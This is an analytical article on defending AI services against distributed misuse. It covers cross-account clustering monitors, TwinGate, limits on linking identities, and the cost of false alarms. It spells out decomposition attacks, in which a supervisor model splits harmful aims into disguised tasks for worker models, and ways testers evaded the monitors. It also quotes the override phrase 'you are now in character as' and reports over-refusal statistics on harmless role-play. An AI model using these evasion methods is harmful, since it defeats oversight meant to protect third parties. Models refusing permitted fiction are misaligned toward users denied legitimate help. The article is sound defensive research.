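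Anthropic's announcement includes no recall or false-positive rate, but it shows that the company was prepared to accept a gap in its monitoring. Anthropic says it is insufficient to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data, yet it gives eligible customers ZDR on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS is ready for them.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It looks for patterns across related interactions while keeping zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI's staff can't access the content. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. This signal can alert OpenAI to a customer who is misusing the model, but it may contain too little information for staff to recognise a false alarm.

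## Finding a campaign spread over many accounts

An adversary with enough accounts can keep Isak and Dressman's inventory, or any other per-account record, below its limit. The service then has to search all its users' traffic for requests that belong together. Two systems published in the spring of 2026 do this, and both caught most of the campaigns in their own tests. In August, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proved that a service can't tell from requests alone whose answers end up together, and reported a test in which such defences failed.

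### A distributed attack for testing

Brown and colleagues had to build a distributed attack to test a monitor against. A supervising model is given the whole aim and assigns narrow tasks to worker models, each of which starts with no information about the others. The supervisor presents the tasks as ordinary engineering work and combines the results. The supervisor is usually gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and the workers are copies of GPT-5.2, which is stronger.

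The team tried the attack on ten hard problems from Cybench, a collection of security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone and 37% with the workers' help. It solved 40% when it didn't disguise the tasks, so the disguise barely lowered its success rate. GLM-5, a more capable supervisor, solved 90% both alone and with disguised help. Hiding a campaign from a hosted model's monitors is therefore mainly useful to an attacker whose own model can't solve the problems alone.

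A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack that split a task within a single conversation. At similar false-positive rates, it caught only about 20% of the distributed attacks.

### Pooling suspicion across accounts

The team's own monitor combines the clustering described earlier with suspicion scores. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and scores its suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
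2. The system places the request in a cluster of similar ones, whichever accounts they came from.
3. The cluster stores the request and its score, removes duplicates and ranks its entries from most to least suspicious.
4. The system calls a second language model if the new request has a high score that falls short of outright refusal, or if the cluster contains enough evidence. To count as enough, the cluster's k highest scores must add up to more than a threshold, and k earlier entries must each exceed a minimum score.
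5. The second model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it.

The second model also receives information about which session each entry came from. It is instructed to treat suspicious steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition in one session.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold for the sum is 1.5, and the service refuses any single request that scores 0.8 or more. Three accounts send pieces of an attack that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The service would answer each piece by itself, but together they score 1.6, so the second model reads them. A thousand recipe requests scoring 0.05 each would total 50, but only the top three count, so their sum is 0.15.

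A busy cluster can still trigger a review by accident. If one innocent request in 500 scores 0.5 or more, a cluster of 100 requests will probably contain none, but a cluster of 10,000 will contain about 20. The second model reads only a few requests, so it might also read some of those 20 instead of the attacker's.

The cost of checking request t is

T_t = O(1) + O(d × M_t + M_t log M_t) + q_t × C_cc.

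The total computation consists of one reading by the standard monitor, the search for the nearest clusters, and occasionally a reading by the second model. O(…) means that the computation grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. M_t is the number of clusters and d is the length of an embedding. d × M_t covers the comparison with every cluster's average, and M_t log M_t covers sorting the results. q_t is 1 if the system calls the second model and 0 if it doesn't, and C_cc is the computation that call requires.

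With 20,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, the comparison takes 20 million multiplications, which a modern processor does in a fraction of a second. The O(1) term may well be the largest for most requests, because it stands for a language model reading a conversation. A service that runs a standard monitor already does this step. In the team's tests, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor alone, and the few sent to the second model accounted for most of the delay.

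### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed 50 distributed attacks into innocent sessions of coding and web browsing, and repeated the test five times with different innocent sessions. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

| Innocent traffic, relative to harmful | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
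| 10 times | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 85% | 4.3% |

Clustering helped at both traffic levels. At the higher level, it halved the false positives needed to catch 85% of campaigns.

The standard monitor's drop from 75% to 55% mostly reflects the stricter false-positive rate. Extra traffic can't have caused it, because that monitor judges each conversation separately. Extra traffic does affect the clustering monitor. To catch 85% of campaigns, it needed a false-positive rate of about 3% in the lighter traffic and 4.3% in the heavier. A real service would probably have far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one, and the team acknowledges that the clustering monitor's advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows.

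The standard monitor's 75% is also much higher than the 20% in the team's first experiment. In the second test, a single refusal counts as catching the campaign, which may explain part of the gap.

Clustering also caught campaigns earlier. At the 99th percentile, which describes the slowest detections, attackers completed 25 harmful turns before the first refusal, compared with 37 under a standard monitor that caught 68% of campaigns. The measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so some of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns. Twenty-five turns may still be enough to do a lot of damage.

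The false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often security professionals would be wrongly flagged. The test policy banned the kind of exploit used in security puzzles, and the innocent traffic was mostly ordinary software and web work. The team did not add matched benign requests, such as a company's authorised test of its own systems.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally couldn't.

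They found two main weaknesses. Changes in vocabulary could scatter one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the team changed the monitor to check a set of related clusters instead of one, and to send the second model only the most suspicious entries, without duplicates.

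Some testers tried to mislead the second model through the text it reads, for example with fake approvals. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the exercise, so we can't tell from these figures how useful the final version would be on a real service.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Testers reused variants of a prompt that had nearly worked, even after switching to a new user name, and the variants fell into the same clusters. The monitor flagged a harmful request more often when other sessions contained more related activity. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a point. The result agrees with what Sabolić's team found about rewording, but here the attackers were people with inside knowledge of the defence.

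Brown and colleagues write that their monitor "does not solve distributed misuse", because a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The monitor depends on the pieces of a campaign sharing something that a general-purpose embedding model can recognise.

### TwinGate: an embedding trained on aims

An embedding model can also learn to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when they have little in common on the surface. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained one for a service that sees only a stream of anonymous requests.

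They took 8,681 harmful aims and had three language models split each one into harmless-looking pieces. The training method, asymmetric contrastive learning, pulls the pieces of one harmful aim towards each other and pushes everything else away from them. For a harmful piece i, the training program tries to reduce this quantity:

L_i = −(1 / |P(i)|) × Σ log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ].

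z_i is the embedding of piece i, and z_i · z_p is its cosine similarity to piece p. P(i) is the set of other pieces with the same aim, and the outer sum runs over them. The sum inside the brackets runs over every other request in the training batch, including innocent ones. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose the batch contains one other request serving the same aim, with a similarity of 0.2, and one innocent request with a similarity of 0.6. With τ = 1, the fraction is e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^0.6) = 0.40, and L is −log 0.40 = 0.91. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.69 and L falls to 0.37.

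The method is asymmetric because innocent requests are never used as i. Training pushes harmful pieces away from innocent requests, but it doesn't pull innocent requests towards each other. Performance collapsed when a symmetric version was used. The training also included the original, unsplit aim. A question about folders and a question about encryption may be far apart, but if training draws both close to "write ransomware", they end up close to each other.

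A second embedding model, which the researchers left unchanged, measures ordinary similarity of meaning. The two models work together as follows:

1. If the unchanged model finds an earlier request with nearly the same meaning, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, if the trained model places the request close enough to any earlier request, TwinGate blocks it.
3. If neither model finds a close match, TwinGate allows the request.

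The first step protects innocent users who ask a common question. Without it, the trained model would find the previous person's identical question close by and block the new one. Sun and colleagues say the step also protects users whose requests merely share a topic. But it applies only to near-repeats, so the trained model must keep apart two different innocent questions on the same topic. If TwinGate wrongly blocks the first person to ask a question, this step makes it block the next person too.

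TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful aims it hadn't trained on, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. An aim counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one of its pieces. Brown's team measures false positives per conversation instead of per request, so the two systems' rates are closer than they look.

The first piece of a campaign gets through unless it happens to match someone else's request, because there is no earlier piece to compare it with. On average, the first block came at piece 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one lowered recall from 77% to 73% and delayed the first block to piece 3.4.

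To keep writing style from revealing which pieces came from attacks, the researchers used the same three models to split both the attacks and about 250,000 innocent tasks. Recall fell only slightly on pieces from a model left out of training. However, the innocent tasks were ordinary, and the researchers removed any request that a safety classifier had flagged. As with Brown's monitor, the test contained no set of innocent people asking for the same pieces as the attackers.

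### Speed, memory and adaptive attacks

TwinGate runs without a large language model. On four GPUs, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, roughly ten times as many as safety classifiers with seven to eight billion parameters. 99% of requests took less than 300 milliseconds.

Memory is a tighter limit. One 40-gigabyte processor can store about six million requests, and at seven million the delay rose sharply. A service that receives 1,000 requests a second reaches six million in 100 minutes. To cover a longer period, TwinGate merges old requests that resemble each other. It still worked well with room for only a quarter of the requests, even when the pieces of each attack were spaced as far apart as possible. At that ratio, the same processor would cover a little under seven hours of the service's traffic. Detecting an attacker who waited a week between pieces would require a much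 larger store.

Sun and colleagues also ran live attacks with CKA-Agent, an automated system that splits a task and adapts to refusals. It succeeded in 99% of attempts without TwinGate and 9% with it. Rewording every piece raised the success rate against TwinGate to 16%. An attacker with a full copy of the defence, who optimised each request against it, reached 18%. Allowing more attempts made little difference in any of these cases, because TwinGate also stores failed requests, which make the attacker's later requests easier to recognise.

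### Two identical logs

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which has the same first author as *TwinGate*, questions what any such search can establish. It distinguishes two ways of grouping requests:

- A linkable group contains requests that the service can connect to each other, for instance through an account, their timing or their network route.
- An access coalition contains requests whose answers all reach one party.

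Harm depends on access coalitions, but the service can observe only linkable groups, and the two don't always match. A job fraudster with three accounts that the service can't link is one coalition spread over three groups, while a reseller's account is one group containing many coalitions.

Suppose a service records the following requests:

| Time | Linkable group | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | A cover letter for a programming job |
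| 9:20 | B | Answers to likely interview questions |
| 9:45 | C | A draft reference from a former manager |

The service's log is the same whether one fraudster controls all three accounts and combines the answers, or the accounts belong to three honest people who never meet.

Any rule that uses only the log makes the same decisions in both worlds. The first row is the same, so the first decision is the same. The log and the past decisions are then still identical when the second row arrives, so the second decision is the same too, and so on to the end. This also holds for a rule that uses chance, because we can give it the same coin tosses in both worlds. A rule that answers all three requests therefore gives the fraudster everything, and one that blocks the third to stop the fraudster also blocks an honest applicant in the other world.

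The argument also applies to anything the service computes from the log, such as embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and the model's own replies. A more intelligent monitor would interpret the requests better but still couldn't determine where the answers go. Evidence from outside the log, such as proof that one person controls all three accounts, can favor one explanation over the other.

The proof rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how common each world is. If 99 out of 100 logs with a given pattern came from attackers, a service could block the pattern and be wrong only once in a hundred. Brown's monitor and TwinGate both rely on such patterns. The number of innocent people a rule must block therefore depends on what other users ask for.

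### What a single attempt allows

The paper calculates this cost for the case where nothing visible distinguishes an attacker's request from the matched benign requests for the same piece. It assumes that the defender has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request supplies, and that the attacker chooses everything in advance and doesn't retry.

To stop a task, the defender only has to withhold one necessary piece. Withholding the piece that the fewest innocent people ask for causes the fewest wrongful blocks. Suppose a task has three pieces, and 10, 20 and 50 innocent people ask for them. Blocking everyone who asks for the first piece stops the attacker and wrongly blocks 10 people. If the defender flips a coin and blocks everyone who asks for that piece only on heads, this stops the attacker half the time and wrongly blocks five people on average.

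Let D be the sum of these cheapest costs over all tasks, and B the number of wrongful blocks that the defender can afford. The lowest attack success rate that the defender can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − B / D).

In the paper's benchmark, 91 tasks have 11,393 matched benign requests in total, and D is 1,998, so stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of the matched requests. A cap of 1% allows about 114 wrongful blocks, and the formula gives 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%. A defender who concentrated on the tasks that take the fewest wrongful blocks to stop could do better on average, and prevent a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.2% of matched requests.

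The defender wrongly blocks far fewer requests if innocent users are recognisable. If innocent users ask for a certain piece repeatedly from established accounts, while the attacker uses a new account, the defender can allow the familiar accounts and block the new one. In the most favourable arrangement in the paper, this stopped every attack while wrongly blocking 0.8% of matched requests. When every innocent request also came from a new account, that figure went back up to 17.5%.

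### What changes with retries

An attacker who can retry needs only one success for each piece of a task. Suppose a task has six pieces and each attempt at a piece has a 20% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. With one attempt per piece, the attacker almost never gets all six. With five attempts per piece, the chance of getting any one piece is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the chance of getting all six is 9%. With 20 attempts per piece, the chance of getting all six is 93%.

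Retries are especially damaging to a rule based on distrust of new accounts. In the favourable arrangement above, the attack success rate rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The attacker can also learn from each response which approaches work. In a simulation, an attack program given only the service's decision to allow or block each request reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. The defender learns much less from the same response, because they can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an innocent person.

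That simulation assumes that the defence keeps no record of earlier attempts. TwinGate does record failed attempts, and in its own live test, more attempts barely helped the attacker. The simulation therefore shows how quickly an attacker can exploit a fixed weakness, but it probably overstates how much retrying helps against a defence that records earlier attempts.

The paper's more general result covers defences that use a record of earlier attempts. The outcome depends on how the service counts mistakes. Innocent users retry too, so if a defender mistakes one for an attacker and blocks five attempts, that single error produces five wrongful blocks. Under a fixed cap on blocked requests, the defender can therefore stop fewer attacks, and the attacker's success rate approaches 100% as the number of retries grows. If the service instead counts one mistake for each innocent user who never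 gets an answer, the best achievable trade-off is the same with retries as without.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The benchmark consists of small programs with an unauthorised purpose, which the researchers ran only in an isolated environment. Two commercial models refused each task when it was presented whole, and the attacker's own model, which had no safeguards, couldn't complete it alone. But the hosted model answered each of the 365 pieces separately, and the combined answers passed the tasks' automatic tests. Each matched benign request had to produce code that passed the same test as the attacker's piece, so both requests obtained the same help.

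The researchers capped wrongful blocks at 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. They compared ten policies, including no defence. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with one attempt per piece and the percentage of matched requests blocked. The first pair of columns covers 21 tasks held out from the training and calibration sets of the 91 tasks, and the second covers 23 tasks from unfamiliar families. Every policy stayed within the cap for ordinary traffic.

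| Policy | Attacks succeeded | Matched requests blocked | New families: attacks succeeded | New families: matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word patterns | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Safety classifier (Granite Guardian) | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering, after Brown's monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary, read by a model | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
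| Related requests, read by a model | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| List of supplied capabilities | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No policy stopped more than 3% of the attacks while staying within both caps. A separate test allowed retries on the new families and included about twelve matched requests for every attack request. In that test, every policy within the caps had let all the attacks through after two attempts.

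The results for the copies of existing systems are weak evidence against the originals. Four of the policies, including the copy of Brown's monitor, used the same two-billion-parameter model. It read only the first 400 characters of each request, and nearly every matched request began with a longer block of background text, so the model almost never reached the request itself. The copy of TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. A repaired version still couldn't block anything within the caps, because almost every request had a near-identical neighbour in the store.

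The last row is much stronger evidence that knowing what a request supplies is not enough. This policy received the exact list of what every request supplies, so it made no errors in identifying this, but it still had to block 22% of matched requests to stop every attack. A hypothetical defender who could also see who receives each answer would stop every attack without blocking anyone else.

However, part of the difficulty comes from the test itself. The researchers assigned the attacker's role at random among requests for the same piece, so the wording couldn't reveal the attacker. The experiment measures what happens under that condition, but can't show how often it holds in real traffic. The difficulty also depends on the number of matched requests. With only one per attack request, the policy that reads a running summary held attack success on the new families to 40% with one attempt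 and 84% with up to five, while staying within the caps.

### Why the results differ

The two positive results and the limit rest on different assumptions.

| | Brown's monitor | TwinGate | The limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What connects the pieces | Related content and raised suspicion | A resemblance learned from other split aims | Nothing that matched requests lack |
| Innocent traffic in the test | Coding and web sessions | General requests and ordinary split tasks | Matched requests and ordinary chats |
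| When the defence succeeds | It refuses one request | It refuses one piece | The attacker never obtains some necessary piece |

In the first two columns, few innocent people send requests like the attacker's, so blocking the pieces affects few of them, and a pattern across accounts is good evidence of a campaign. This may well be the case for an intrusion into a particular company's network, but it clearly isn't for job fraud, because thousands of honest applicants request the same pieces every day.

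An alarm ends Brown's main test, but on a real service the attacker could continue from another account unless the alarm led to more than a refusal. TwinGate's live attacks are a fairer test in this respect because the attacker kept going. But they included no matched benign requests, so they don't show how many innocent people would have lost access to the same help.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reaches a similar conclusion about campaigns to copy a model. It tests detectors that look for groups of accounts whose requests shift in the same direction. On 17 weeks of real conversations not used to design them, the detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. Such a detector can find a campaign only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of innocent users. A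 customer who ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts set off the same detectors in at least 87% of weeks.

The campaigns in those tests made up 14% to 50% of the observed accounts. In larger populations, where they made up 2.5% or less, no detector achieved useful recall with a tolerable false-alarm rate. The attacker's accounts still stood out as a group, but the detectors could no longer identify which accounts belonged to it.

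### Making identity count

A service can limit what each party does only if it can tell parties apart. Suppose a task has m pieces, the service allows each identity q of them, and a new identity costs the attacker c. The attacker then needs m / q identities, rounded up, and pays c for each. With six pieces and a limit of two, the attacker needs three identities. If accounts are free, the limit only delays the attacker a little.

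New accounts are often easy to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed traffic from the companies copying Claude with unrelated requests from its other customers, which made the accounts harder to classify.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proposes remedies that either add evidence from outside the requests or restrict what an attacker can do. The most direct is to link accounts reliably through verified identity, payment records or reputation. Privacy-preserving credentials could in principle prove that a user has only one account without revealing who they are.

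Some providers already ask for identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification* requires an undamaged physical photo document, such as a passport, and rejects scans and student cards. An Anthropic employee said the check applies to a small number of flagged accounts, as a way to appeal, according to the Miami Herald, but the policy also mentions routine checks. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* reports that organisations must verify themselves before using OpenAI's newest models. Forrester expects this to tie each developer to one organisation, which would make it harder for the same person to return under another name.

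Verifying an account doesn't prove who is using it. In one of its September 2026 cases, Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a check when the account opened would have identified the company rather than the criminals.

Partial linkage can be useful. In the extraction study, a detector given 30% of a campaign's accounts found between 96% and 100% of them by looking for others that moved in the same direction. That result is optimistic, because the researchers also gave the detector the campaign's size and set its thresholds with knowledge of the test data. Still, it suggests that a few accounts linked by a shared payment card could lead to many of the rest.

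The same study also proposes an active test, in which the service slows a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test took about three months and caught every campaign that reassigned its work. It also flagged between 82% and 98% of innocent teams that had a backup arrangement.

A service can also make retries expensive by banning an identity after one blocked attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a six-piece task takes 30 attempts on average and uses up 24 identities. At $50 each, that is $1,200, which might deter a petty fraudster but not an intelligence service. The rule would also punish innocent users whose requests the service had wrongly blocked, unless they could appeal quickly.

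The remaining remedy is to control what happens to the answers. A provider can limit an agent's permissions, or run the agent's code only in an isolated environment where the provider can see which outputs someone combines. This suits agents that need the provider's tools, but it offers little protection when the useful answer is a paragraph of text, because the user can copy it and combine it with answers from other accounts.

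## False alarms and what they cost

If a detector on a large service wrongly flagged even 1% of innocent conversations, nearly all of its alarms would be false, because so few conversations are harmful.

### Base rates

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, ten of them harmful, and its detector has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, the detector flags 8.5 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about one alarm in 1,180 is correct.

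The share of harmful cases in the traffic is called the base rate. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that false alarms limit such systems much more than their ability to recognise an intrusion does. The same is true in this example, where perfect recall would only raise the share of correct alarms from one in 1,180 to one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to roughly r × p, or 8.5 false alarms per million innocent conversations.

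This result depends heavily on the assumption that ten conversations in a million are harmful. If a thousand in a million were harmful, one alarm in 13 would be correct.

Even in the first case, a flagged conversation is about 85 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, so it deserves a second look. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system that works this way. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

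If the second stage also had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors were independent of the first stage's, about 7.2 harmful conversations and 100 innocent ones would remain. About one alarm in 15 would be correct, but overall recall would fall to 72%. The real gain is probably smaller, because two classifiers given the same text tend to misclassify the same conversations.

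### Small rates over many turns

A filter that wrongly blocks one innocent turn in a thousand gets many chances to do so in a long conversation. If its mistakes are independent, the share of fifty-turn conversations with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%.

False alarms come in groups. A conversation usually stays on one subject, so if the filter wrongly flags one question about poisons, it will probably wrongly flag the next. Many systems also carry an alarm's effect forward, for example in a running score or a blocked cluster.

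Grouping turns can change how false alarms are spread across users, even when the false-positive rate per turn stays the same. In a thousand conversations of 50 turns, each with a different user, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% wrongly blocks 50 of the 50,000 turns. If the mistakes are independent, about 49 users lose one or two turns each. If the mistakes all fall in one conversation, one user loses all 50 turns and the other 999 are unaffected.

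*Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, a page by the independent developer yurukusa, describes something close to the second case. According to the page, some Claude Code users in June 2026 found that after one false alarm, the service kept blocking messages in the same session, even "hi". Rewording didn't help, because the alarms had nothing to do with the wording. A likely explanation is that the software resends the whole conversation with every message, so whatever triggered the first alarm was still there.

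### The measured rates

The table gives the false-positive rates of the main systems described so far, alongside their recall.

| System | Unit | Innocent traffic | Harmful share of test | Wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Sabolić and colleagues) | Message | Real opening prompts, filtered to be clearly harmless | None | 3.5% | 91–100%, in separate runs |
| TwinGate | Message | General requests and ordinary split tasks | About 3% of tasks | Under 0.2% | Over 76% |
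| Cross-account monitor (Brown and colleagues) | Conversation | Coding and web sessions | 9% | 2.4–3.1% | 81–87% |
| The same, busier traffic | Conversation | Coding and web sessions | 1% | 1.5% or 4.3% | 66% or 85% |
| Peak + Accumulation (Corll) | Conversation | Nearly all real chats | 5.5% | 1.2% | 91% |
| DeepContext | Conversation | Chats and training data for assistants | 21% | 3.5% | 83% |
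| TurnGate | Conversation | Innocent questions in the same technical fields | Half | 16.6% | 82% |
| Magnet | User | Histories that include failed attacks | Half | 3.6% | 75% |

TwinGate appears to be the best of these and TurnGate the worst, but the table doesn't support a ranking.

False-alarm rates are hard to compare partly because some are per message and others per conversation. If each message had an independent 0.2% chance of setting off a false alarm, about 4% of twenty-message conversations would contain at least one, more than three times Corll's per-conversation rate. The clustering rate was measured only on opening messages, so it gives little idea of how often the defence would interrupt a long conversation.

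The share of harmful traffic also matters when a defence keeps one record for all users, because innocent requests can land in a cluster that an attacker has filled. Sabolić and colleagues tested an adversary who tried to get ordinary topics blocked. The adversary's 250 requests made up only 0.1% of all traffic but added 5.2 percentage points to the share of innocent requests blocked.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* is missing from the table because it reports precision at different levels of recall instead of a single false-positive rate.

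### Clean test conversations and real ones

The false alarm rate probably depends most on which innocent conversations are used in the test. Zhang and colleagues, who built Conf-Guard, used GPT-4.1 with the same safety instructions to judge several sets of conversations. It stopped none of the innocent conversations that other models had generated, but it stopped between 12.8% and 14.0% of the real ones from WildChat.

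Recall at a fixed false-positive rate varies just as much across datasets. When Zhang's team allowed their own system to stop 5% of innocent conversations, 3.4% of attacks succeeded on one generated dataset, compared with 47.2% on a dataset that paired human-written attacks with WildChat conversations.

A detector tuned on clean data can become unusable on a live service. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that reads the protected model's internal signals, scores each stretch of a conversation and keeps the highest score. It separated attacks almost perfectly from 183 generated conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, with an AUC of 0.98. The AUC fell to 0.76 when the attacks were compared with 2,000 real WildChat conversations. A threshold set on the generated conversations wrongly flagged more than 90% of the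 real ones.

The real conversations were messier, but conversation length also explains part of that difference. The generated conversations were mostly two turns long, while the researchers matched the WildChat sample to the attacks in length. A detector that keeps the highest score has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation, and the researchers recommend thresholds that take length into account.

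Rewording the benchmark used to set a detector's threshold can also change its false-alarm rate. Mishra and colleagues ran their CRA-Net detector on about a thousand innocent ShareGPT conversations, using thresholds chosen to catch 90% of the benchmark's attacks. It flagged 11.6% of the conversations with the threshold set on the original benchmark and 20% with the threshold set on the paraphrased version.

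Even an accurate average can hide a group that a detector stops most of the time. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, the policy that kept a running summary blocked 64.7% of matched benign requests on unfamiliar tasks, but only 0.075% of ordinary ones. If one innocent request in a thousand were a matched one, the combined rate would be

0.001 × 64.7% + 0.999 × 0.075% = 0.14%.

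A service that refused nearly two-thirds of the requests from people whose work resembles an attack would still seem to have solved the problem if it published only the 0.14%. Tech Jacks Solutions makes a similar objection to Anthropic's report that under 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback. That figure is an average over all sessions, and the software that developers build on the model is not a random sample of them.

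### Who is wrongly stopped

False alarms most obviously affect security researchers, because they write and test the same kinds of programs as attackers. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research and defensive work while it is still calibrating them. Biologists have a similar problem. According to 0dev's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biosecurity Guardrails, Reducing False Positives by 85%*, Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to block far fewer harmless biology questions. A cut that large suggests the earlier version stopped a lot of ordinary work, though a percentage reduction doesn't show how many blocks remain.

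Filters that look for particular phrases can wrongly flag novelists and role-players. Corll traced his 121 false alarms to role-play, stories with authority figures and legitimate discussions of what AI can do. Someone who tells the model "you are now in character as" a pirate uses much the same words as someone trying to remove its restrictions. Corll attributes the problem to the phrase list and thinks better patterns could fix it without changing the scoring formula.

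Language models understand fiction better than a phrase list does, but weaker ones still make this mistake. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four models 35 harmless role-play prompts, including one in which a mage asks about assassination by dream magic. DeepSeek-R1 answered all of them, while Llama 3.3 refused about 9%, DeepSeek-Coder 37% and Qwen2-VL 49%. All four models are now old, but the differences between them suggest that a cheap monitor may be especially likely to flag writers' harmless fiction.

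Some people lose access because of what someone else did, either on an account they share or in a cluster that happens to include their question. They can't avoid the alarm by being careful, and they may never learn what caused it.

### When an innocent user tries again

Users often reword a harmless question after a refusal, and a semantic limit may count each new version as further evidence of an attack. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured what such users gain by persisting, using 398 questions that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a student on a social media marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure. For each question, they listed the harmless pieces of information the user needed, about 18 on average, and counted how many a model supplied.

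The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations of four to twelve turns with 14 models. In some, the user explained their innocent purpose at least once. In others, the user only reworded the question, objected to the refusal or made small talk.

| | Information supplied, lowest to highest model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 10.5–37.6% | 31.4% |
| Purpose stated in the first message | 25.1–72.1% | 63.2% |
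| Later turns, without an explanation | 15.3–49.6% | 42.8% |
| Later turns, with an explanation | 37.0–75.2% | 65.4% |

Rewording and objecting helped a little, while explaining helped a lot. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because those conversations were equally long. Comparing these conversations with the single replies exaggerates the value of persistence, since the longer format gave the model several chances to supply each item.

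A limit that ends the conversation after one refusal would leave these users with only what they got in the first reply. That is the main argument for letting people try again, but attackers can explain themselves too, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did. In Zheng's simulations, every user who explained was honest by design, so the results don't measure how well a model would recognise a false explanation. In conversations with explanations, the worst reply also scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than the first on a five-point harmfulness scale, depending on the model, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 points in conversations without explanations.

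An explanation also has to stay in the text that the model or monitor receives. Yuan's team wrote thirty scenarios, such as an ethics course, each with twenty prompts that were safe in that setting but often looked unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered more than 60% of the prompts on average, and Qwen2-VL refused around 70%. However, from the second prompt on, the models received only the new prompt and up to four of their own recent answers, without the scenario description, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable given that input.

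A monitor that keeps only the latest or most suspicious messages can make the same mistake. If a novelist describes the plot in the first message and asks about a murder weapon forty messages later, a buffer of suspicious messages will probably keep the question about the weapon without the plot description that explains it. Dropping innocent messages can help a monitor detect an attack, but some of those messages may be the only evidence that the user's purpose is harmless.

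### What a false alarm costs

Two services with the same false-positive rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what happens after an alarm. As a first estimate,

expected cost = number of false alarms × harm per false alarm.

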